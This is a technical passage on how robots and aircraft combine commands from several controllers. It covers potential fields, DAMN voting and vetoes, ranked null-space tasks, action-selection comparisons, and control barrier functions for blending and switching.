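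Koren and Borenstein complained that most researchers tested potential fields in simulation, and that those who used real robots drove them slowly. Their corridor formula shows why both groups could miss the oscillations. A simulated robot that turns instantly and has no sensing delay has T + τ = 0, so it is stable in any corridor. For a real robot, the minimum corridor width for stability depends on speed. The table uses CARMEL's values and changes only the speed, V.

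| Speed (m/s) | Minimum corridor width for stable motion (m) | Gap on each side of a robot 0.8 m wide (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.78 | none; the robot does not fit |
| 0.4 | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.69 | 0.44 |
| 1.6 | 2.12 | 0.66 |

At a tenth of its normal speed, CARMEL would be stable in every corridor it could enter, so an engineer who tested it only at that speed would never see the fault.

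In tight places HARV moved from side to side in what Arkin calls a dance-like motion, even though it travelled at only about 0.1 metres per second. Its sensors and computer took two to three seconds to produce each update, during which it travelled between 0.18 and 0.37 metres. The corresponding distance for CARMEL, V(T + τ), is 0.29 metres, so both robots acted on information that was out of date by a similar distance. HARV still reached its goals without hitting anything, but it took longer.

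Arkin expected the problem to disappear once processing and communication became faster, while Koren and Borenstein thought it might be impossible to solve. Each view makes sense for the robot in question. Almost all of HARV's delay came from sensing and computing, so a faster computer would have helped it a great deal. It would have done little for CARMEL, a heavy vehicle whose motors were slow to respond and whose delay came mainly from steering. Even with a sampling time of zero, the corridor width required by the formula would fall only from 1.69 metres to 1.58.

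### Choosing a gap, or planning a way out

Koren and Borenstein replaced potential fields with the vector field histogram. The robot still keeps its grid of cells, but uses it to record how densely obstacles occupy each direction instead of turning the cells into a single force. It then looks for ranges of directions that are clear enough to drive through and picks one close to the direction of the goal. A doorway appears as a gap between two peaks in obstacle density. The post appears as one peak with a gap on either side, and the robot takes one of the gaps. Koren and Borenstein report smooth motion without oscillation on the same hardware and with the same sampling time as before. Voting schemes do something similar with scores from several behaviours.

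The histogram is still a local method, so a clear direction may lead into a dead end. Koren and Borenstein had first handled traps with rules of thumb, which got the robot out but tended to produce roundabout paths. They switched to a global planner, which computes a new route from the available map when the robot detects that it is trapped.

Arkin's system also hands control to a planner, either when the robot has slowed almost to a stop or when it has missed a deadline for reaching its goal. The deadline is necessary because a robot going round in circles never slows down. Arkin also added a schema that outputs a small random vector, enough to push the robot off a point where forces balance exactly. Neither remedy affects oscillation in a corridor, where the robot may be making good progress until it hits the wall.

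### Fields without traps

Another reply was to design the potential so that it has no local minima in the first place. Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek did this around 1990 with navigation functions. In the simplest case the robot is a point, and the obstacles are discs that do not touch. If d is the distance to the goal, the function is

φ = d² / (d²ᵏ + β)^(1/k),

where β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer boundary. Each factor is zero at the edge of its obstacle and positive outside it. The function equals 0 at the goal and 1 at the edge of every obstacle, so a robot that moves downhill never reaches an edge. Rimon and Koditschek proved that if k is large enough, the goal is the only minimum.

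*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* describes a related method that uses harmonic functions to eliminate local minima, even among many obstacles. The value of a harmonic function at any point is the average of its values on a circle around that point, so no point can be lower than all its neighbours. The paper demonstrates the method in simulation with a bar-shaped robot.

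Both methods require the environment to be known in advance. In a navigation function, the right value of k also depends on all the obstacles together, so adding an obstacle may mean choosing k again. These requirements remove much of the appeal of motor schemas, which let a programmer add a behaviour without considering the others.

Some balance points also remain. For any obstacle, some starting positions lead the robot left and others lead it right, so there must be positions in between from which it goes neither way. In a navigation function, these lead to saddle points, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others. A robot can stop at a saddle point only if it arrives along an exact line, and the slightest disturbance sends it on. The guarantee of reaching the goal therefore covers almost every starting position. It also doesn't account for delay. A robot that follows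 the slope it measured a moment ago can overshoot in a field with no local minima, as CARMEL did in its corridor.

### Two pilots and two sidesticks

Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls also add commands together. Each pilot has a sidestick, a small joystick that sends signals to the flight control computers, and moving one stick doesn't move the other. According to the documentation of FlyByWire, a project that recreates Airbus aircraft for flight simulators, if both pilots use their sticks at once, the computers add the two orders and limit the total to the full deflection of one stick. Two green lights also come on, and a voice announces "DUAL INPUT".

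A sum works better than an average here as long as only one pilot is flying, because the other stick is at rest and adds nothing, whereas an average would halve every command. Summing causes problems when both pilots act. If one pulls fully back and the other pushes fully forward, the commands cancel. If one pulls fully back and the other tries to correct with a half push, half a pull remains. And if both recognise the same danger and each makes the right correction, the aircraft receives twice the correction it needs, up to the limit.

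Each stick therefore has a button that gives its pilot priority. According to AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer*, pressing it gives immediate control, and holding it for 30 seconds lets the pilot lock out the other stick. The button replaces fusion with arbitration, but the last pilot to press and hold it always takes control, even if the other pilot understands the situation better.

The French air accident investigation authority (BEA) explains in *Dual inputs* that these aircraft have the warning because pilots find it hard to see each other's stick movements and cannot feel them through their own sticks. The BEA cites a 2006 Airbus analysis that treats many dual inputs as minor. Some are short accidental movements, and others are brief interventions by a pilot who wants to adjust the flight path.

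The accident people most often connect with this design is the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. Within a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally, and it stalled and did not recover.

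At 2:11:37 the other copilot said "controls to the left" and took priority. The copilot who had been flying took priority back almost immediately, without saying so. The BEA judged that by 2:12 only a very determined crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have regained control. The flight recorder shows simultaneous inputs from both sticks at about 2:13:47, some 40 seconds before the aircraft hit the sea.

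The simultaneous inputs therefore came too late to explain the stall. The BEA attributes the accident to inconsistent airspeed readings, inappropriate control inputs, a procedure the crew did not apply, late and insufficient correction of the flight path, and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. Neither dual input nor the lack of a link between the sticks appears among its causes or recommendations. The commands that led to the stall came from one pilot with sole control, so an arbitration scheme would have passed them on unchanged.

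The report does say, in discussing monitoring, that one pilot cannot easily observe the other's stick inputs, and that the second copilot was not necessarily aware of how far his colleague was pulling the nose up. It adds that flying at night and in cloud makes the aircraft's attitude, particularly pitch, harder to monitor. Some commentators have given the sticks more weight. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* calls the sidestick design a major contributor to the accident. That criticism concerns how little each pilot could learn about the other's commands, not how the computers combined them.

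Linking the pilots' controls makes a conflict easier to notice, but it does not determine whose command should take priority. In April 2022, the crew of an Air France Boeing 777 abandoned a landing in Paris. The plane's two control columns normally move together. The captain pushed the nose down while the first officer commanded it up. FlightGlobal reports that both pilots acted on the controls for 53 seconds, and that the columns were no longer moving together for 12 of those seconds.

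## Do voting and ranked tasks avoid those faults?

Fixed priorities and summed commands both use a single command from each controller, which hides its second-best options from the rest of the system. Rosenblatt and Payton (1989), in *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control*, attributed basic limits of subsumption to this hidden information. They proposed breaking behaviours into much smaller units and keeping the units' ratings of the alternatives available until the final choice.

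### How DAMN counts votes

Rosenblatt developed the idea into DAMN, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, which ran on Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles. The candidate actions are steering arcs, each with its own curvature κ, the inverse of the turning radius. Every behaviour gives every arc a vote v between −1 (against) and +1 (for). An arbiter multiplies the votes by weights that sum to 1 and adds them up:

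V(κ) = w₁v₁(κ) + w₂v₂(κ) + …

The arbiter then smooths the totals with a bell-shaped mask and finds the highest one. It fits a parabola through that total and its two neighbours, and sends the curvature at the parabola's peak to the vehicle. Without the parabola fit, the steering would jump from one listed arc to the next.

In Rosenblatt's example, one behaviour prefers a curvature of 0.040 and another prefers 0.000 (straight ahead). The summed votes are highest at 0.035, and after smoothing and interpolation the command is 0.033. The result looks like a weighted average, and voting behaves much like one when preferences are close together. Two equal bell curves add up to a single peak halfway between them if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. If they are further apart, the sum has two peaks with a dip in the middle, and the arbiter picks one of the peaks.

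This matters for the robot that hit a post because it averaged two commands, one to steer 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right. If both behaviours vote with bell curves that have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the combined vote keeps two separate peaks and the robot goes round one side of the post. If the standard deviation is 35 degrees, the peaks merge into one straight ahead and the robot still hits the post. Voting reliably removes the fault only if some behaviour votes against steering straight ahead.

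In DAMN, the obstacle avoidance behaviour votes for clear arcs, strongly against arcs that lead to an immediate collision, less strongly against those that lead to one several metres further on, and mildly against near misses. Smoothing the vote totals can still cancel a weak vote against an arc. If five neighbouring arcs have totals of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, a mask that gives each arc half the weight and each neighbour a quarter raises the middle arc to 0.70 and lowers the two beside it to about 0.63, so the middle arc wins.

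DAMN's voters included ALVINN, a neural network that had learned to steer from low-resolution camera images. Each of its output units represented one turn, and training shaped the outputs into a bell curve centred on the turn that would follow the road. DAMN only had to resample that curve into votes. A remote operator could also steer by casting a bell curve of votes around the desired turn, so obstacle avoidance still had an influence. Neither the network nor the operator could control the steering alone, but either could help outvote a behaviour that was right.

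Behaviours also vote at different rates, and the arbiter uses the latest vote from each. A reflex might vote ten times a second and a route planner once every ten seconds. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 50 metres between the planner's votes, so the arbiter may be using votes for arcs that start from a place the vehicle has already left. Rosenblatt's thesis offered an alternative in which behaviours rate possible states of the world, such as positions, because the rating of a position stays valid while the vehicle moves. The arbiter then works out which command leads to the best state.

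### How safety loses a vote

Suppose a robot has three behaviours, and an obstacle stands straight ahead on the road to its goal.

| | Weight | Vote for straight ahead | Vote for soft right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.40 | −1 | +1 |
| Road following | 0.35 | +1 | −1 |
| Goal seeking | 0.25 | +1 | −0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **+0.2** | **−0.075** |

The robot drives at the obstacle. The avoidance controller has the largest weight and casts the strongest possible vote against this, but the other two controllers together outweigh it.

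Since votes run from −1 to +1, a safety behaviour with weight w can put a safe arc ahead of a dangerous one by at most 2w, while the other behaviours can reverse the order by up to 2(1 − w). The safety behaviour is therefore guaranteed to prevail only if w exceeds one half, and it needs more weight if it votes at less than full strength. For example, if it gives +1 to a clear arc but only −0.2 to an arc with a distant obstacle, it needs a weight above 0.625.

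DAMN's reported insensitivity to weights is consistent with this. The vehicle reached its goals without hitting anything in one set of runs with weights of 0.75 for avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking, and in another with 0.9 and 0.1. Avoidance had a majority in both cases, so a full-strength objection could not be outvoted. Adding behaviours can remove that majority. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 correspond to 3 parts and 1 part, so two further behaviours with 2 parts each reduce avoidance to 3 parts in 8, or 0.375, even though the avoidance behaviour itself has not changed. DAMN was supposed to let designers add behaviours while the safety behaviours kept their function, but a weighted sum with normalised weights does not ensure that.

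Votes can also overstate what is at stake. One of DAMN's route planners computes the cost c of reaching the goal by way of each arc, and votes

(c_max − c) / (c_max − c_min).

The planner always gives the lowest-cost arc a vote of 1 and the highest-cost arc a vote of 0, whether the costs range from 100 to 101 or from 100 to 500. As a result, a trivial detour can count as much against avoidance as a very large one.

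### Vetoes and empty ballots

A veto removes an arc before the arbiter compares totals. If avoidance vetoes straight ahead in the example, soft right wins because its total of −0.075 is the highest remaining. Safety then no longer depends on the weights, which affect only the choice among permitted arcs. The arbiter must apply the veto after smoothing and also check the interpolated command, because the peak of a parabola can lie between a permitted arc and a forbidden one.

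Several vetoes may leave nothing to choose from. DAMN has a behaviour that votes against turns sharp enough to tip the vehicle over. On level ground, the limit is

|κ| ≤ ηg/v²,

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and η is the distance from the centre of gravity to the wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. With η = 1 and a speed of 15 metres per second, the sharpest permissible curvature is 0.044 per metre. If a wide obstacle blocks every arc gentler than 0.06, and both behaviours have a veto, no arc survives.

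The vehicle may still have a permissible action, which is to brake first and then turn. At 12 metres per second the tip-over limit rises to 0.068, which makes the arcs between 0.06 and 0.068 permissible again. A vote on steering alone cannot select this sequence. But braking from 15 to 12 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes about 8 metres, and by then the obstacle is closer and requires a sharper turn. A system with vetoes therefore needs a fallback for when every option is vetoed, and the vetoes have to come early enough for the fallback to work.

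DAMN handles speed separately. In its first version, the speed was the maximum speed multiplied by the winning steering total, so the robot in the table would have approached the obstacle at a fifth of its maximum speed. In a later version, each speed behaviour proposes the highest speed that meets its own constraint, and a speed arbiter takes the lowest proposal. If the proposals are 9, 12.8 and 15 metres per second, the command is 9, whereas their average of about 12.3 would exceed the strictest limit.

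Taking the lowest proposed speed works because any speed below a limit also satisfies it, so the lowest proposal meets every behaviour's limit. Steering can't be combined this way, because a soft left may suit a behaviour when both straight ahead and a hard left do not. Taking the minimum also lets one faulty behaviour stop the vehicle by proposing zero. Separate votes on speed and steering can produce mismatched pairs, so many of DAMN's speed behaviours take the chosen turn as an input.

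Voting does not prevent hesitation or dead ends either. If a left and a right arc have nearly equal totals, a little noise can change the winner at every count. DAMN therefore has one auxiliary behaviour that favours the current heading and another that votes against reversing the current turn. Its goal-seeking behaviour abandons an unreachable point once the vehicle is close enough to both that point and the next. Designers had to add these rules, much as they had to add random pushes and deadlines to Arkin's schemas.

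### Giving a lower task what is left over

Vetoes divide actions into permitted and forbidden ones. Another approach ranks the tasks and performs each one using only motions that do not disturb the tasks above it. A person carrying a full cup has to keep the hand level but can still move the elbow. Sentis and Khatib (2006) built a controller for humanoid robots that works this way. It gives constraints top priority, performs tasks such as moving a hand through motions that do not affect the constraints, and controls posture with the freedom that remains.

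The method relies on a little linear algebra. Let q̇ be the velocities of the robot's joints or wheels. Task 1 requires some quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, to change at the rate ẋ₁. A matrix J₁, the Jacobian, converts joint velocities into that rate, so ẋ₁ = J₁q̇. Usually many joint velocities produce the same rate, and the pseudoinverse J₁⁺ picks the smallest. The null space of task 1 consists of all motions that leave its quantity unchanged. The matrix N₁ = I − J₁⁺J₁ projects any motion onto the null space, which means that it removes the part that would affect task 1. With two tasks the command is

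q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + N₁J₂⁺ẋ₂.

Since J₁N₁ = 0, the second term has no effect on task 1, whatever task 2 demands.

Suppose a robot can move in any direction on a floor. An obstacle is close by to the east, and the first task is to back away from it at 0.2 metres per second. The second task is to move towards a goal in the north-east, with a velocity of 1 metre per second east and 0.5 north. J₁ is (−1, 0), because moving east reduces the distance to the obstacle, and N₁ removes the eastward part of any velocity.

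| Scheme | East (m/s) | North (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | −0.2 | 0 | backs away without progress |
| Sum of commands | 0.8 | 0.5 | approaches the obstacle |
| Ranked tasks | −0.2 | 0.5 | backs away while moving around it |

The ranked version performs the first task exactly and keeps the half of the second task that does not conflict with it. Gianluca Antonelli, Filippo Arrichiello and Stefano Chiaverini applied this projection to mobile robots under the name null-space-based behavioural control. They compared it with layered control and motor schemas in two case studies with a Khepera II, a wheeled robot about seven centimetres across. Two case studies can demonstrate the difference in the table but are too few to measure how often each method fails.

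### What happens when ranked tasks conflict

If the goal lies due east, directly behind the obstacle, the projection removes the second task entirely. The robot backs away to its preferred distance and stays there, in the same kind of trap that stops robots in potential fields. A robot on a floor has only two directions of motion, so two obstacles in different directions can use up both and leave none for reaching the goal. A humanoid with dozens of joints can satisfy many more tasks at once, which is one reason the method is so common in humanoids.

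Partial conflict causes a different problem. The formula above does not perform task 2 as well as it could, because it calculates the motion for task 2 first and deletes part of it afterwards. A more exact version takes the deletion into account:

q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + (J₂N₁)⁺(ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁).

Suppose the second task is now to move along a line at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot is free to choose its motion across the line. If the line runs 45 degrees north of east, the exact version commands about 0.9 metres per second to the north. If it runs only 5 degrees north of east, task 1 already controls nearly all of the motion that would help, and the command rises to 8 metres per second. In that case the simpler formula commands a harmless 0.04 metres per second but produces hardly any progress. A designer who uses the exact version has to limit its commands near such conflicts.

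Motor limits can also violate the ranking. If the robot in the table has a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and scales its whole velocity down to fit, it backs away at only 0.11 metres per second instead of 0.2. The goal task has then reduced the speed of the obstacle task, which the formula was supposed to prevent. If the speed limit were ranked above both tasks, the robot could back away at the full 0.2 metres per second and still move north at 0.22.

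An equation is also an awkward way to describe most safety constraints. For example, a robot may have to stay at least half a metre from an obstacle, but a task that fixes the distance at half a metre would pull it back whenever it moved further away. A designer can switch the task on only near the obstacle, but then the task may switch on and off repeatedly at the threshold.

Hierarchical quadratic programs accept inequalities directly. A quadratic program finds the command that minimises a squared error while satisfying linear constraints. The hierarchy solves one such program per rank. The first finds the smallest violation w₁ that allows some command u to satisfy

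A₁u ≤ b₁ + w₁.

The program for the second rank minimises its own violation while keeping the first rank's violation at the minimum already found. Each later program does the same for all the ranks above it. Suppose the top rank limits the robot's approach to the obstacle to 0.3 metres per second. If the goal task requests 1 metre per second east and 0.5 north, the robot moves at 0.3 east and 0.5 north. Further away, where the limit might be 2 metres per second, the constraint stops having an effect without any switch. Adrien Escande, Nicolas Mansard and Pierre-Brice Wieber developed a solver fast enough to run such hierarchies in the control loop of a humanoid robot.

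When constraints of the same rank conflict, the program minimises their total squared violation. If an obstacle approaching from the east requires the robot to move west at 0.2 metres per second or faster, and one from the west requires it to move east at 0.2 or faster, the robot stands still and breaks both constraints equally. If the constraint for the eastern obstacle ranks higher, the robot moves west at 0.2, towards the other obstacle. The method therefore fuses constraints within a rank and arbitrates between ranks. The solver always returns a command, so an engineer has to monitor the violations to notice that a safety constraint has failed.

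### Tyrrell's animal and Bryson's reply

Direct comparisons between these families are rare, and the largest used a simulated animal. In *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993), the animal had several needs at once: to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep clean, sleep in its den and mate. Its score was the number of times it mated in its lifetime. Tyrrell ran each of five selection mechanisms 6,600 times, spread over a standard world and three variants.

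An extended form of Rosenblatt and Payton's network had the highest average score, 8.31. It rates the actions against every need and makes no decision until the last step. A drive model, which picks the most urgent need and serves only that one, scored 6.23. A decision hierarchy, which picks a winner at every level, scored 6.11. Konrad Lorenz's model of instinct, in which urges build up like water in a reservoir, scored 2.71, and a network by Pattie Maes that spreads activation between actions scored 0.25.

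Tyrrell attributes much of the advantage to compromise. With food to the west and a hazard to the north, the winning mechanism can move the animal west, which serves both needs, while a hierarchy that has already chosen to avoid the hazard moves it south. But open ratings alone were not enough, because the basic version of the network, which summed its inputs, always scored zero. It had no tendency to prefer eating to looking for food. Tyrrell added penalties for delay and uncertainty, and a rule that combines the strongest support for an action with the strongest opposition to it instead of adding everything up. So his result supports keeping the ratings open, but not the weighted sum that DAMN uses.

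In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson later tested her own hierarchy in the same worlds. It follows one branch at a time and ignores information that matters only to the others. But control returns to the top at every step, so the agent can stop eating when a predator appears.

| World | Drive model | Decision hierarchy | Tyrrell's extended network | Bryson's hierarchy |
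|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.44 | 6.69 | 8.09 | **9.12** |
| Altered perception | 3.29 | 3.48 | 3.61 | **4.02** |
| Poorer navigation | 6.41 | 6.48 | 8.16 | **9.67** |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 8.78 | 7.79 | **13.38** | 11.23 |

Bryson's hierarchy won in three of the four worlds, but its overall gain was not statistically significant. It coped much better when she made food scarce. In the standard world, its score fell by a tenth, to 8.17, while the score of Tyrrell's network fell by two fifths, to 4.77. The hierarchy was also easier to build, with 26 thresholds compared with the network's 264 weights. The virtual-world study *Assessing the performance of different behavior selection architectures* compared agents that used fixed thresholds, winner-take-all selection or voting, and similarly found that the voting agents' survival depended heavily on how quickly different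 resources satisfied their needs.

These results do not settle whether fusion is better than arbitration. Tyrrell's network beat the older hierarchies but lost to a newer one in most worlds, so the details of each mechanism matter at least as much as its family. In the world with altered perception, the network led the decision hierarchy by only about one standard error. Each researcher also designed the mechanism that did best in their own study. Bryson raised her animal's score by a quarter by trying 4,400 random settings of six thresholds and retesting the best few. Her hierarchy also draws on parallel processing. *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, her review of several traditions of agent design, recommends combining hierarchical selection with a separate system that monitors the environment in parallel.

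The score is a poor measure of safety. Bryson's first version of the animal only pursued mates. It lived for less than half a day on average, yet it scored more than 2, compared with 0.25 for Maes's network. A mechanism can therefore gain points by accepting risks that would be intolerable in a vehicle. The animal's poor perception also made it detect predators that were not there. When Bryson gave these alarms a very high priority, they kept interrupting its mating, and when she gave them a low priority, it died sooner.

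### Changing the method during a run

Scheutz and Andronache simulated agents that needed both food and water, to test whether agents could benefit from switching between fusion and selection. One kind normally added up its attraction to both resources, but pursued only one when its supply of that resource fell below a critical level. In 40 simulations of 10,000 steps for each condition, significantly more of these agents survived than of those that always fused or always selected, whether resources were scarce or plentiful. A second kind selected by default and fused when another resource was close. These agents did no better than agents that never switched when each kind lived alone, but outlasted them when they competed for the same resources.

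They also tested a Pioneer robot that had to reach an orange ball among boxes and chairs. When the ball lay to one side beyond a narrow passage, a fixed sum of attraction and repulsion failed in all ten runs. They then added a component that temporarily increased the attraction whenever the robot lost its way, and the robot got through in eight of ten runs. This was still fusion, but with changing weights. When the researchers made the passage too narrow to use safely, both versions got stuck in all ten runs, moving towards the gap and away again. They also tried a supervisor that detected the lack of progress, switched to selecting one behaviour at a time and turned off the attraction to the ball. With it, the robot got around the obstacle in all ten runs.

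The supervisor succeeded because it took into account whether the robot was making progress, which neither the sum nor the selection rule did. Ten runs per condition in one arrangement of boxes are enough to show that switching can free a stuck robot, but they provide little evidence about how often a supervisor would switch at the wrong moment.

In a further experiment, Scheutz and Andronache let the robot delete sonar inputs that seemed unnecessary as it learned a route, which also removed the repulsion those inputs caused. On one course, the robot got stuck in four runs out of ten with all its inputs. With two inputs deleted, its average time was 45 per cent shorter than in the runs it had completed before, but it bumped into obstacles in six runs out of ten. An alarm then overrode the fused command and backed the robot away, but the bumpers triggered the alarm, so it could act only after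 contact.

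## When does a combination provably keep a safety constraint?

A barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set, so a controller can act before contact rather than after a bumper triggers an alarm. An engineer can also use the function to prove that certain combinations of controllers always keep the system inside that set.

### The barrier condition

Most of these proofs concern systems whose motion is linear in the command. If x is the state and u is the command, then

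ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the system moves without a command and g describes how the command changes that motion. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but doubling the command always doubles its effect.

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the barrier condition as

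ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. On the edge it may not fall at all.

The condition works because of Nagumo's theorem. Roughly, a system stays in a set if, at every point on the edge, its velocity points inwards or along the edge. A controller that satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set therefore makes the set forward invariant, provided that the slope of h is never zero on the edge and the controller is locally Lipschitz. Locally Lipschitz means that a small change in the state changes the command by at most a proportionate amount.

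Since the motion is linear in u, so is ḣ, and the condition takes the form

a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ 0.

Here b measures how strongly each component of the command raises h, and a contains everything that does not depend on the command. At a given state, a and b are fixed, so the safe commands form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This boundary is an upper or lower limit if the command is a single number, and a straight line if it has two components.

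### Why averages of safe commands are safe

Suppose two controllers propose u₁ and u₂ at the same state, and both commands satisfy the condition. Then for any weight w between 0 and 1,

a + b·[(1 − w)u₁ + wu₂] = (1 − w)(a + b·u₁) + w(a + b·u₂) ≥ 0,

because neither term on the right can be negative. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of controllers. The weights may vary with the state, as long as the blended controller remains locally Lipschitz.

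One of the proof's four assumptions is that every controller satisfies the condition for the same barrier function. The controllers may use different functions α, because the blend then satisfies the condition with whichever α is larger at each value of h. But the guarantee fails if any controller does not satisfy the condition. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly expects a crash and jerks the wheel. Blending that command with a sound autonomous one can produce an unsafe trajectory.

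The set of possible commands must also be convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. A blend of two admissible commands is then admissible too, as van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*. A thruster that is either off or running at between half and full power fails this requirement, because the average of "off" and 60 per cent is 30 per cent, which it cannot deliver.

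The remaining assumptions are that the model is accurate and that the controller updates its command fast enough. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system deviates significantly from the model. Fast updates matter because the condition must hold at every instant, but a computer keeps each command fixed until the next update. A discrete-time version of the condition instead sets a minimum for h at the next step. But Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting problem is generally not convex, so an average of two acceptable commands may be unacceptable.

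### A cart with a limit

A cart moves along a track at exactly the speed commanded, so ẋ = u. Its position x must not exceed 1, which gives h = 1 − x and ḣ = −u. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 2h.

The cart may move at speed 2 when it is one unit from the limit and at speed 1 when it is half a unit away. If it always moves as fast as the rule permits, it gets ever closer to the limit without reaching it.

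The primary controller always commands 3, and the backup controller always commands −1. If the backup has weight w, the cart's speed is 3(1 − w) − w = 3 − 4w, so the condition requires

w ≥ (3 − 2h)/4.

The table also shows the weights for a primary controller that commands 9.

| Position x | Highest permitted speed | Backup weight needed, primary commands 3 | Backup weight needed, primary commands 9 |
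|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With the primary at 3, no fixed weight lets the cart approach the limit without eventually crossing it. Any weight below 0.75 keeps the cart moving forward until it passes the limit. At a weight of 0.7, for example, it moves forward at 0.2. A weight of exactly 0.75 stops the cart wherever it is, and a larger one drives it backwards.

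The proof about averages does not cover most of this table, because the primary's command violates the condition at every position beyond −0.5. The blend is safe only if the backup has enough margin to make up for the violation. At x = 0.9, the primary exceeds the speed limit by 2.8 and the backup is 1.2 below it, so the backup needs a weight of at least 2.8/(2.8 + 1.2) = 0.7. Van Wijk and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest sufficient weight in the more general case where the conditions apply along the whole path the backup controller would follow from the current state. They tested it in simulations, including one of a fixed-wing aircraft.

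If the primary commands a speed p, the backup needs a weight of p/(p + 1) at the edge, which is 0.9 for p = 9 and 0.99 for p = 99. If the primary's commands have no known bound, the only safe weight at the edge is 1, which the F-16 controller in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses there.

The cart also shows what happens when the other assumptions fail. Suppose the track slopes, so that the cart moves 0.2 faster than commanded. If it always receives the highest permitted command, it settles at x = 1.1, even though every command satisfies the rule. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.2 can restore the guarantee by changing the rule to u ≤ 2h − 0.2. Slow updates can also violate the constraint. If the computer updates the command every 0.6 units of time, a cart at x = 0.5 may travel at speed 1 for the whole interval and end at 1.1. The original rule is safe only with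 update intervals of 0.5 or less.

### Controllers that are safe for different reasons

Separately designed controllers will often have different barrier functions. Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal method for constructing a barrier function, and that different valid functions describe different safe sets.

Suppose a robot moves in a plane with whatever velocity it is commanded, and both of its coordinates, x and y, must stay between −2.5 and 2.5. It has two controllers:

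A: u = (4y − x, −y)

B: u = (−x, 4x − y)

Each controller eventually brings the robot to the origin, though by an indirect path. Controller A has the barrier function h_A = 6 − x² − 4y², whose rate of change under A is 2(x − 2y)², so it never falls while A is in control. The states where h_A is non-negative form an ellipse inside the permitted square, so A is safe from any starting point in that ellipse. The same argument shows that B is safe within the ellipse given by h_B = 6 − 4x² − y², which is A's ellipse turned by 90 degrees.

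The equal-weight average of the two commands is (2y − x, 2x − y). From the point (1, 1), which lies in both ellipses, it drives the robot outwards along the diagonal at increasing speed. The robot leaves the square after 0.92 units of time, although either controller alone would have kept it inside. No shared barrier function can therefore certify both controllers from (1, 1), because their average would then be safe too. Averaging commands steered a robot into a post for a similar reason, since each original command was safe on a different side of the post.

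Alternating between the controllers can fail too. If A controls the robot for half a unit of time and B for the next half, the robot moves from (1, 1) to (1.82, 0.61) and then to (1.10, 2.58), which is outside the square. At the switch, h_A is still positive but h_B is −7.6, so B's guarantee does not apply.

### A matching condition for switching

The remedy is to check the incoming controller's barrier function before each switch. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, prove that this works for controllers that each enforce their own barrier condition. The system stays in the union of their safe sets if three things hold:

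- The barrier function of the active controller is non-negative at all times, including the moment it takes over.
- Some admissible command always satisfies the active controller's condition with room to spare.
- The number of switches in any finite period is finite.

In the example, A may hand over to B only when h_B is non-negative. Under A, the robot starts at (1, 1), leaves B's ellipse almost immediately, and returns only after about two units of time, near (1.2, 0.1). B can then take over safely.

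The limit on the number of switches excludes infinitely fast chattering. Jiang and Clark enforce it with two thresholds. The system may leave a controller only when that controller's barrier function has fallen to a low threshold η_l, and it may switch only to a controller whose barrier function is at least a higher threshold η_h. If no barrier function changes by more than L per unit of distance, and the state moves by at most D per unit of time, the interval between switches is at least

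(η_h − η_l)/(DL).

The thresholds therefore create a dwell time, a minimum period for which each controller stays active, without needing a timer.

One example applies the method to a simulated robot that has to go around a square obstacle. Four linear barrier functions, one for each side, together covered more of the free space than a single fourth-degree polynomial. Verifying them under the two-threshold rule took 0.16 seconds, compared with 197 seconds for the polynomial.

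A shared barrier function makes the check at each switch unnecessary. The proof in *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems* (2024) uses the fact that the state does not jump at an ordinary switch, so if the function's value was on the safe side just before the switch, it still is just after. But shared functions are harder to find. Anand, Jungers and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* that the requirements are so restrictive that one may not be found even for a safe system.

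If the arbiter can switch between controllers in any order, a proof that uses several barrier functions must cover every possible sequence of controllers. Anand and colleagues prove that leaving out even one sequence, such as controller 1, then 2, then 1 again, makes the method unsound, because some unsafe system would pass the test. An engineer may omit a sequence only if something else prevents the arbiter from producing it.

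### When constraints conflict

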